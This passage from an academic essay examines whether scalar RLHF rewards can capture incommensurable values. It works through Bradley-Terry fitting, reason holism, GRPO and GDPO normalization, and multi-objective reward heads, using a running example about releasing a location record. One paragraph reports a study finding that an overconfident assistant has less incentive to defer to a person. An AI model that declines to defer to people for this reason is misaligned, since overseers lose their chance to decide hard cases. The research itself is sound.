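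$$[r(A^+) - r(A)] + [r(A) - r(B)] + [r(B) - r(A^+)] = 0$$

If the scores reproduced the raters' preferences exactly, each difference in score would equal the log-odds of the corresponding preference, so the log-odds would also have to sum to zero. An even split contributes 0. If 99 percent of raters prefer A+ to A, that comparison contributes 4.6, and if all of them do, its log-odds are infinite. In either case the sum is not zero, so no scalar reward fits these preferences exactly, however large the network or the sample.

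Dong and colleagues also divide a reward model's shortfall into two parts. A typical reward model turns a response into a list of features and then scores the features. Coarse features lose information because some different responses end up with the same list. Finer features lose less but can expose more comparisons that no score can reconcile. The location record shows both effects. If the features leave out the irrelevant detail, all three responses get the same score, and the model correctly predicts even splits for B but fails to predict that A+ improves on A. If the features include the detail, the model captures the improvement but also acquires the two false preferences. Its loss per round is then 1.73, compared with 2.08 for the coarse model and 1.39 for a predictor that could match each pair separately. A developer who chose between the two reward models by fit would pick the one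 with the false preferences.

Dong and colleagues tested this division on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot replies. As the features became richer, the loss from coarse features fell and the loss from irreconcilable comparisons rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness. They prove a similar result for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't avoid the problem.

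Their subject is disagreement among annotators, not incommensurable values. They give each annotator a complete utility function, and the problem comes from pooling the annotators. Their main lower bound on the loss covers cycles in which annotators clearly favor one option in every pair, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so it doesn't give a figure for a pattern with two even splits. The cancellation test still applies to incommensurable values, because it depends only on the pooled percentages, whatever produced them.

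Developers would struggle to find the cause from comparisons of pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a proof that when annotators differ, such data cannot identify the mix of preferences among them, and that developers would need rankings of three or more responses. Even one person's choice is ambiguous. In Wang's example, a choice of Lisbon over Barcelona gets the same label whether the person simply prefers Lisbon, picked arbitrarily between cities they couldn't rank, or found the choice hard and then reached a preference by deliberating. Developers could add "incommensurable" as an answer, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty.

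### Trade-offs settled in advance

Wang's main argument concerns AI agents that work as optimizers, choosing the option that scores best on their objectives. Any two options can be compared on a single reward, so an agent that maximizes one never faces a choice that is hard by its own ranking. Wang concedes that this may not apply directly to language models, which predict the next token and don't optimize over real options such as cities to visit.

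For language models, Wang points to training instead. Developers often train a model toward several objectives, as DeepSeek did when it balanced the accuracy of its R1 model against alignment goals. The reward is still a scalar, and developers settle the trade-offs when they construct it, before any user asks about a conflict.

Liver allocation, another of Wang's examples, shows how a trade-off can be settled in advance. One possible rule ranks patients across the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once officials have set the penalty, the rule produces a single ranking for every liver, and nobody has to weigh regional fairness against transport risks again. But Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of versions of such rules and reported total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances separately. They left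 the choice among the efficient versions to policymakers, who could see the drawbacks of each. In the location record, by contrast, nobody chose to put the trimmed release 0.76 above withholding.

Wang argues that Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, also settles trade-offs during training through a scalar reward. In this method, a model judges responses against a list of principles written in ordinary language, and its verdicts help to train the assistant. If one principle protects personal data and another favors helping people in danger, the model still has to mark one reply to the rescuers as better or call the two equal. Training then fits the reward to these verdicts as it would to those of human raters.

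*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the difficulty arises when a system applies the principles to a case, because applying them requires the commensuration that value pluralists say is impossible. It makes a similar point about methods that keep several objectives separate, since a system using them must still weight the objectives implicitly, break ties arbitrarily or defer to a human when it acts. This is a problem for critics of scalar training, because if every way of applying values to a case requires commensuration, the requirement comes from acting rather than from the score.

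Wang's claim about timing avoids this problem. An official who applies the principles when the rescuers call can examine the request, find that the reasons don't settle it, and ask for more information or consult a colleague. An assistant trained to favor release at odds of 1,900 to one may also say that the choice is hard, but it will release the record nearly every time. Still, "settled" is too strong for conflicts that no rater saw. The reward model also scores these, but only by extrapolating from other cases. And a trade-off fixed in the reward constrains the assistant only to the extent that the policy uses the score as its own measure.

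### Answering without ranking

Defenders of scalar training can still argue that an assistant that must answer will favor something, with or without a score.

But an assistant can act without ranking A+ against B. It could choose between them at random and never choose A, which would respect the raters' only firm preference. A scalar reward can produce this policy if A+ and B get equal scores and A gets a far lower one. Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't yield those scores, because a very low score for A would imply that raters strongly prefer B to A, and they don't. For this request, then, the critics' complaint narrows to how developers derive the scores, since different scores would have led to a better policy.

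Whether randomizing is acceptable depends on why the raters couldn't rank the options. Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that options which cannot be compared fall outside rational choice, so it is permissible to flip a coin between them. She also permits a coin flip under uncertainty and in vague cases. But if the options are on a par, she says, that relation never makes a coin flip permissible. On her view, an assistant that randomized over the location record might be handling a hard choice as badly as one that followed a false ranking. Wang agrees that picking arbitrarily often seems wrong in weighty cases, at least for people, but finds it entirely appropriate when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona.

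In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. She would have the machine recognize a hard choice and refer it to a person, who can resolve it by committing to one of the options. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes the project she now leads to redesign how AI systems handle such decisions.

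Current ways of collecting preferences may make an AI less likely to defer to people. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which an assistant learns a person's preferences and can then act, defer to her or do nothing. They prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the assistant, because she may choose at random and reverse herself when offered the same pair again. An assistant that takes her to be irrational and is too sure of what she wants has less incentive to defer to her. The assistant may therefore be less likely to defer when she can't rank the options, although her inability to rank them would be a good reason to consult her.

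Referral also has drawbacks. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and possibly dangerous. In the case of the location record, referring the decision to an official keeps the record from the rescuers until the official responds, and abstaining keeps it from them indefinitely.

Raters can also judge referral. If developers include it among the candidates and raters reliably prefer it to A, A+ and B, training on a single score will teach the assistant to refer the case without having to rank the trimmed release against withholding. The scores would still contain the false preference for A+ over B, though, and it could affect what the assistant does whenever referral was unavailable.

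## The case that context-sensitive reasons survive scalar training

A reward model gives each response a single number, but that number depends on the prompt. This allows a view between the two already described: scalar scores rank every pair of responses, but they need not give privacy a fixed weight, because the same disclosure can matter a lot in one conversation and hardly at all in another.

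### Reasons that depend on the case

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration which favors an action in one case may count against it in another, or may not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The remark's humor is often a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, the humor may give no reason at all. Philosophers call the offensiveness a defeater. A receptive audience is an enabler, because the humor counts only if someone will appreciate it. An unduly somber mood intensifies the reason, and other circumstances can weaken it.

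The location record works the same way. The fact that it gives a person's exact whereabouts is a reason to release it when rescuers ask for it and a reason to withhold the same record when a violent former partner does.

Dancy's opponents, whom he calls atomists, can build the circumstances into the reason. They might say the full reason is "gives the exact whereabouts of someone in danger to people who will help", and that this always favors release. The encyclopedia reports the worry that reasons this detailed would seldom recur, which makes it hard to say that anyone acts on them.

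Dancy takes holism to undermine moral principles, but critics reply that reasons could vary from case to case in a regular way. On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favor only when the action is consistent with the moral law. Reward models are finite functions, so any variation they capture must follow some formula. That is compatible with holism but fits less well with a further claim that Selim Berker attributes to particularists, that no finite formula tells us how reasons combine into a verdict. If that claim is true, a reward model might match good judgment in the cases it is given but not in every possible case.

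### A formal account of reason-based choice

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe a chooser with two components. A salience function M picks out the properties that the chooser cares about in each context K. A fundamental preference relation ranks bundles of properties, and this ranking stays the same in every context. If P(x,K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, the chooser perceives the option as

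$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K)$$

and picks an option whose bundle ranks highest.

Context can affect the choice through either component of this formula. Dietrich and List imagine a dinner guest who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind when she can, because that would be impolite. She cares about the same things at every party, but whether taking an apple is polite depends on what else is in the basket. They call this context-relatedness. Another guest has the same manners until someone serves chocolate-covered fruit, and the smell makes him forget politeness and take the largest fruit available. The context changes what he cares about, which they call context-variance. They associate context-relatedness with sophisticated choice and context-variance with bounded rationality, though they allow for exceptions.

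Suppose an assistant releases a location record in a search for a missing child but withholds it in a routine inquiry. Its choices might always depend on whether the disclosure goes further than the request justifies. Or they might depend on safety whenever a prompt mentions a child, and on privacy otherwise. Testing the assistant on a routine inquiry that mentions a child in passing would help distinguish these explanations.

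Some explanations are harder to tell apart. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Someone who cared only about the color of the cup would make the same choice. Researchers could swap the cups to find out which explanation is right, but a training set in which every urgent request also sounds urgent leaves the same ambiguity about whether the policy responds to the urgency or to the wording.

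Dietrich and List point out that their chooser can be described as having either one ranking of options as the chooser perceives them or a different ranking of the options themselves in each context. A reward model can also be described in both ways. Its score r(x,y) is one function of prompts and responses, but once the prompt is fixed, it ranks only the responses to that prompt. Whether the score is a common measure across contexts depends on how training relates the scores for different prompts.

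Their account doesn't remove preferential gaps. If the fundamental ranking has a gap between the two best bundles, neither ranks at least as high as the other, and the model yields no choice.

### What a single score leaves open

Suppose that releasing the record scores 2 for privacy and 8 for safety, and that withholding it scores 8 for privacy and 2 for safety. These scores are the same in both situations, but safety has four times the weight of privacy in the search and a quarter of its weight in the routine inquiry.

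| Situation | Privacy weight | Safety weight | Score for release | Score for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a missing child | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Routine inquiry | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

Each response gets one number, but which response scores higher depends on the situation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores imply that 97 percent of raters prefer release in the search and 97 percent prefer withholding in the routine inquiry. Fixed weights on safety and privacy could not produce this reversal, because release would lead by the same amount in both situations, six times the safety weight minus six times the privacy weight. A scalar reward can therefore represent trade-offs that have no constant exchange rate.

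The example works only because the amounts stay the same. Suppose instead that both values always have a weight of 1, but releasing the record scores 10 for safety in the search and 3 in the routine inquiry. Release then beats withholding by 12 to 10 in the search and loses by 5 to 10 in the inquiry, although the exchange rate never changed. So a reversal in a model's choices doesn't show that its weights changed unless researchers have held the amounts fixed.

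Training also leaves the scores for different prompts partly unconnected. Take any reward r and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and the added amount cancels:

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The likelihood of the raters' choices is therefore the same. In the policy's training objective, the addition comes out as a constant:

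$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)+c(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\big)+c(x)$$

The policy cannot affect c(x), so adding it to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, adding 100 to both scores for the search would not change what the policy should do. The comparisons do not determine whether releasing the record in the search is better than withholding it in the routine inquiry, even though the reward model scores both responses. A common measure such as length would let us compare any two items.

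The size of a unit still affects the best policy. If developers doubled the scores for the search, release would outscore withholding by 7.2 instead of 3.6. With β at 1, the best policy would then multiply the reference model's odds of release over withholding by about 1,340 instead of 37.

Some training methods remove this connection too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1, samples several responses to one prompt and compares their scores. For each response it computes an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from that response:

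$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Scores of 1, 2 and 3 produce advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 10, 30 and 50. Adding a constant to every score in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. They preserve only the order of the responses and their relative spacing. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the scores still matters.

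Normalizing the scores makes them less like a common measure across prompts, but it can make a false preference more influential. If the three responses to the rescuers scored 0.01, 0 and −0.01, the advantages would again be 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a near-tie would push the policy as hard as a large difference.

### Does each context still have an exchange rate?

A critic can reply that the example still has an exchange rate in each context. One unit of safety makes up for four units of privacy in the search, but only a quarter of a unit in the routine inquiry. On this objection, context-sensitive scoring makes values commensurable within each context, and doesn't make it any easier to represent values that are incommensurable within a given context.

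Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a three-stage account in which commensuration can depend on context and leave some options unranked. They conclude that reward learning is unsuitable outside narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to commensurate their values. Context-sensitive weights don't answer this objection, because the scalar score still ranks every option within each context.

It is less clear that every context has an exchange rate. In the search, release leads withholding by 3.6. That lead fits a safety weight of 0.8 and a privacy weight of 0.2, which give an exchange rate of 4, but it also fits weights of 1.6 and 1, which give a rate of 1.6. The scores of these two responses therefore don't determine the rate. Researchers would have to vary privacy and safety separately to find it, and they might find that it changes even within the search, for instance because the first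 personal detail disclosed matters more than the fifth.

A per-context rate commits the assistant to more when the contexts are broader. A single rate for every search for a missing person would be a substantial common measure for those cases. But if each prompt had its own rate, calling it an "exchange rate" would add little to saying that the model scores the responses to that prompt.

Chang's notion of a covering consideration, the respect in which one option is better than another, supports a different reply. In the search, reviewers might ask which response better serves a responsible rescue effort. In the routine inquiry, they might ask which one better fulfills the office's duty to the people in its files. They could answer both questions without converting privacy and safety into a shared unit. If the reward model learned those answers, the weights in the table would be an analyst's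 summary of the rankings, not the method that produced them.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts what Richardson calls weak commensurability, since each conflict has some value by which its options can be ranked. The reply also works only where the reviewers can make the comparison, which they couldn't for the original location record.

The forum post that applied Chang's distinction to RLHF predicted that systems which combine separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness would generalize badly to conflicts whose trade-offs their designers had not considered. A commenter asked whether any major developer really combined the scores without regard to context. The commenter believed that Anthropic instead trained on a mixture of specialized data sets and more holistic judgments, which would let a model generalize without applying the same trade-off everywhere. The commenter was guessing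 about Anthropic's methods, but the objection shows that the prediction assumes one trade-off would apply to every conversation.

### One network for every context

The worked example shows what a scalar reward can represent, but developers fit one reward model for all contexts. Training it on routine inquiries therefore changes parameters that it also uses in emergencies.

In an extreme case, this could apply one exchange rate to both situations. Suppose 90 percent of the comparisons come from routine inquiries and 10 percent from searches, with raters as nearly unanimous as in the table. A reward model that could not distinguish the two situations would have to fit the pooled data, in which raters prefer release about 12 percent of the time. It would favor withholding by about 2 points everywhere, including in searches, where 97 percent of raters prefer release.

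A large language model can distinguish these prompts, and with enough examples it could fit both patterns. The pressure toward a shared rate is greater when examples are rare or the relevant difference is subtle. The network may have no direct comparisons for a request from a hospital treating an unconscious patient, for example, and would then have to extrapolate from other cases. The policy has the same problem because its parameters are shared too. Whether context-sensitive trade-offs survive training is therefore an empirical question.

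### How much priorities change

If a model had one constant exchange rate between two outcomes, that rate should not change with the writing task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five language models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region, receiving a sum of money or saving 100 dogs. They did so either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

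Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a utility to every outcome in each of the five writing tasks. Because comparisons fix utilities only up to an added constant, they set the utility of "no change" to zero in every task. For each pair of outcomes, they then calculated the ratio of the two utilities in each task and compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest.

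For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This multiple was 1.69 for the smallest Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate at which models traded money for human life varied by a median factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it wrote a school essay, in two when it wrote a video script, and in no region in the other three contexts.

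These numbers are evidence against a constant exchange rate, though random error exaggerates them somewhat, since the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true rate is constant. The models' broad priorities were much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So a model can keep nearly the same ranking while its implied exchange rates shift considerably.

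In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. They compared the models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their responses to 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts, such as a government plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o rated on a six-point scale how strongly each response expressed a value.

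When the models moved from the questionnaire to concrete conflicts, benevolence and tradition rose relative to the other values in all ten models, by averages of 0.64 and 0.78 points. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99, and universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature, fell by 0.53. Some of these shifts may come from comparing a questionnaire with free-form answers. The results for pressure avoid that problem because they compare one set of conflicts with another. When the prompt required an immediate and binding choice under high stakes, security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58, and hedonism fell in all ten.

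Instructions had larger effects. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to argue for one side of a conflict, answer neutrally, or argue for the other side. Expression of the targeted value followed the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, with an average difference of 2.46 points between the two sides. When they told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a value as supreme, it came first every time, even when the value was power or hedonism.

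*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model from cognitive science that explains polite speech by the weights a speaker gives to competing goals. The language models' weights shifted predictably when prompts told them to prioritize certain goals. This method tracks changes in weights more directly than counting changed answers does. But following an instruction to favor one goal is different from recognizing, without being told, that the situation calls for it.

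### Relevant features or wording

A holist expects the weight of a consideration to change when a relevant circumstance changes. The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found don't fit this well. Writing for Reddit instead of a teacher may change which opinions are appropriate to express, but it doesn't make a death in one region more or less bad. It is also unclear whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what users expected. In Dietrich and List's terms, the models seem to behave more like the guest who smells chocolate than the polite guest.

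Noise does not fully explain this result, however. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's preferences differed significantly in 37 percent of comparisons between writing tasks. The figure was 10 percent when they paraphrased the questions and 5 percent when they changed the randomness of the model's sampling.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, examined presentation more directly. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign blame. Then they altered the text while trying to keep the moral conflict the same. Small edits, such as changing the weather, reversed or altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models disagreed with their own earlier verdicts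 4 to 13 percent of the time. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent.

One could defend some sensitivity to point of view, because readers may reasonably trust a narrator less about the narrator's own conduct. Sensitivity to where the instructions appear is much harder to defend. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use to set a model's general behavior, changed 22.5 percent of verdicts on unaltered dilemmas. The rate ranged from 11 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39 percent for GPT-4.1.

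The verdicts changed most often in cases where nobody was clearly at fault. Altering the text changed 54 percent of verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 8.9 percent of verdicts that blamed the other party. A scalar score could produce this pattern. Suppose a change of wording adds 1 point to one response's score. If the responses were tied, the probability of preferring that response rises from 50 to 73 percent. If it already led by 3.6 points, the probability rises only from 97 to 99 percent. The same irrelevant change therefore has the most effect in close conflicts, where we would also most want the model to respond to reasons.

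*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found an even larger effect in a single scenario about an AI agent that trades stocks. The experiment changed names, formatting, tool names and wording, but kept the decision and its trade-offs the same. With 300 samples per version, the violation rate varied across versions by 70.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 71.3 points for Mistral Small 3.2. One scenario cannot show how common such swings are, but these two models were clearly responding to something other than the relevant reasons.

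Current models shift their trade-offs with context, and many of those shifts follow features that should not matter. Scalar training's contribution is also unclear. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity comes from pre-training on text by people with different values, because they found it in models from three countries and with different architectures. If they are right, reward training left the sensitivity in place but didn't create it. To find out whether a reward teaches a model to weigh reasons, researchers could test the same model before and after preference training. They would first change one relevant fact, such as whether a child is missing, while keeping the wording nearly identical. Then they would change the wording while keeping the facts the same.

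## The case that separately trained value heads preserve plural values

Developers can also score each value separately. For example, one output of a network could score replies to the rescuers for privacy, and another could score them for the chance of rescue. On privacy, withholding the record (B) beats the trimmed release (A+), which beats the full release (A). On rescue, the two releases tie and both beat withholding. If one reply counts as better than another only when it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one, then A+ is better than A, and B is neither better nor worse than either release. These results match the reviewers' verdicts, including the incomparability that no single score could reproduce.

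A reply is Pareto optimal if no available reply is better in this sense, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such replies. For the location record, the frontier consists of A+ and B. The separate scores therefore contain the gap, but a policy doesn't usually receive them separately.

### Where the separate scores are

Some value heads belong to the reward model, which returns a list of scores for each response. Developers usually combine these scores into one number and train the policy on that number.

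Other heads belong to the value estimator, or critic, a network that some training algorithms use to predict how much reward a response will earn. Comparing the prediction with the actual score gives the response's advantage. Engineers often call the critic's output a "value head" too, but there "value" just means expected reward. A critic can have separate outputs for helpfulness and harm.

Neither kind normally remains in use after training. A system can also keep separate scores available when it acts, so that it can use them or let someone choose how to weigh them. The claim that heads preserve plural values is most plausible for such a system.

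### The argument for vector rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives an agent a vector reward, meaning a list with one number for each objective. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain how an agent can act on one. It adds up each objective's rewards over a whole task, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t$$

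Vectors have no complete order of their own, so the designer usually adds a utility function u that turns **v** into one number. If u is known and fixed, the agent learns the best policy for it. If people's priorities are unknown or may change, the agent can learn a set of policies, each best for a different u, and someone can choose among them at run time.

In their reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. As biological support, they argue that a single reward signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. This inference seems hasty, since a scalar reward that depends on the animal's state could give pain priority now and hunger priority later.

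The practical evidence from Vamplew and colleagues is more persuasive. In their forum post, they report that in some experiments on avoiding side effects, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one. They concede that multi-objective methods generally need more computation.

The case is weaker when u is a weighted sum, because according to the 2024 paper, the multi-objective problem can then be converted into an equivalent one with a single reward. Language-model developers who train on several rewards commonly add them up.

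### Fixed weights undo the separation

The mapping is easy to derive. The policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters so that its average score rises fastest. For head i it is

$$\nabla J_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is the direction that makes response y more probable, and the score determines how far to move. Suppose developers compute this gradient for each head and add the results with fixed weights wᵢ. The last factor is the same for every head, so it comes out of the sum:

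$$\sum_i w_i \nabla J_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big] = \nabla J_{\text{combined}}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient for a single reward equal to the weighted sum, so training on separate heads adjusts the policy exactly as training on that reward would.

Separate critics don't give the policy a different goal. If each head subtracts its own prediction bᵢ(x), the combined prediction depends only on the prompt, so, like c(x) in the earlier derivation, it has no effect on which policy is best. In practice, separate critics may still predict more accurately and make learning steadier.

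Suppose the privacy head gives a full release of the location record an advantage of −3 and the rescue head gives it +3. With equal weights, the two cancel and the response contributes nothing to the update, so the policy learns nothing about the sharp conflict between the heads. A single score that rated the response as average would have the same effect.

Anyone who thinks that heads preserve plural values in a trained policy must therefore identify what breaks this equivalence. Several common techniques break it, though most still produce a single number for each response.

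### Normalizing each reward

GRPO, which compares several responses to one prompt, can lose information when developers add rewards before normalizing. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. Using the sample standard deviation, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

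Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of reward i among the responses to one prompt. A response that beats the other on both rewards now gets an advantage of 1.41, and a response that beats the other on only one reward gets 0.71. A further step rescales all the advantages in a training batch together.

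The formula divides each weight wᵢ by σᵢ, so a value's effective weight depends on how much the current responses differ on it. Suppose one of two responses leads by 5 points on privacy and the other leads by 0.01 on rescue. With equal weights, adding the scores before normalizing them gives the response that leads on privacy an advantage of 0.71. GDPO normalizes the scores for each value separately before adding them, so both leads become 0.71 and cancel.

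This removes the need for a common unit in one respect, because doubling every privacy score would change nothing. But privacy and rescue still trade off against each other, at a rate that depends on how widely the scores vary among a few sampled responses, not on how much either value matters.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on small language models. The table gives some of their results, with a limit of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on response length.

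| Task and model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Responses over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Responses over the limit | 83.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
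| | Programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in most comparisons, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few mathematics tests. Both methods made the 7B model's answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate on AIME. The rewards covered correctness, format, length and bugs, which a program can check. The results are therefore evidence about optimizing several rewards, not about values that people can't rank.

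Liu and colleagues do show that the weight assigned to a reward can be a poor guide to what a policy learns. When they cut the weight on length to three quarters or half of the weight on correctness, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to a quarter. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since a model learns to be brief much faster than it learns to be correct.

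*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated task where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the researchers added penalties to the reward before normalizing, even a lava weight of 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely. When they normalized first and then applied the same weights, avoidance increased gradually with the weight. This is probably because when every attempt in a group does equally well on the goal, lava is the only remaining difference, and normalization scales it up to the same size however small its weight. The same constant exchange rate can therefore produce quite different policies, depending on when developers normalize.

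*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, adopts GDPO for a related reason. If rewards are added first, those that vary most can dominate the total.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A reward model can also choose its weights afresh for each prompt. ArmoRM, which *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced, scores each response on 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety. Its developers took a language model with 8 billion parameters, kept its internal features fixed, and fitted a linear score for each objective to people's or models' absolute ratings. They then trained a small gating network to decide how much each objective should count for a given prompt. In outline, the final score is

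$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

where gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives objective i for prompt x. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses, and came close to a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

A gate like this could produce the reversal between the search for a missing child and the routine inquiry, but so could an ordinary reward model that reads the whole prompt. R(x,y) is also still a single number, so it gives a complete ranking of A, A+ and B.

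The heads do make the trade-off easier to inspect. If the assistant starts releasing too many records, developers can check whether the privacy head scored those responses inaccurately or the gate gave privacy too little weight. How useful that check is depends on the quality of the ratings used to train the heads. Vamplew and colleagues point out that ArmoRM's developers combined several data sets whose attributes were not consistent or compatible with one another.

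*reward-lens* (2026) compared ArmoRM's internal processing with that of Skywork, a reward model with one output. For each pair of responses, it measured how far through the network the score difference reached half its final size. In Skywork this happened about 90 percent of the way through for every kind of comparison. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes the contrast to ArmoRM's separate objectives and gate. But the two models also differ in their training, so comparing one model of each kind can't establish the cause. The study also covers only reward models, and a policy trained on their scores could process values quite differently.

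### Compromises and coin flips

Developers can also combine the heads with a rule other than a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues tried one such rule by rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct. A wrong answer then earns a total of 0, a correct but long one earns 1, and a correct and short one earns 2. This change raised the GDPO-trained 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above its level before training, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The rule gives correctness a priority that a sum of independent rewards doesn't, but a single score with three levels can express the same priority.

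Weighted sums have more trouble selecting compromises. Suppose an assistant can follow one of three deterministic policies, whose average returns for privacy and rescue are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No weights select the third policy, just as none selected the earlier compromise that scored 4 and 4.

Instead of choosing the compromise, the assistant could flip a coin between the first two policies. Mixing two policies mixes their average returns in the same proportions, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves by induction over the steps of a task. The coin flip therefore averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both values, so the example doesn't show that weighted sums miss a good compromise.

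Whether it is really better depends on what the averages hide. Suppose the office cares most about whichever value does worse:

- If it applies this standard to the yearly averages, the coin flip scores 0.5 and the compromise 0.4.
- If it applies it to each case and then averages, the coin flip scores 0, because every case sacrifices one value completely. The compromise still scores 0.4 if each case yields (0.4, 0.4).

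An office that owes every individual some protection should prefer the compromise. A scalar reward equal to the lower of each response's two scores can train that preference. Vamplew and colleagues object that in tasks with many steps, the agent then receives no reward until the end, because the rule requires the final totals. This is less of a drawback in RLHF, where the reward model normally scores only complete responses.

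No fixed score for individual responses can express the standard for yearly averages, because a response's contribution depends on what else the policy does. A response that protects privacy and sacrifices rescue raises the lower of the two averages if privacy is behind that year, but not if rescue is behind.

### A limit on harm

Whether a limit on average harm is met also depends on the whole policy. Suppose a helpful act produces one unit of help and one unit of harm, refusing produces neither, and average harm may not exceed 0.25. If the policy performs the act with probability p, average help and average harm both equal p, so the policy that gives the most help within the limit performs the act a quarter of the time.

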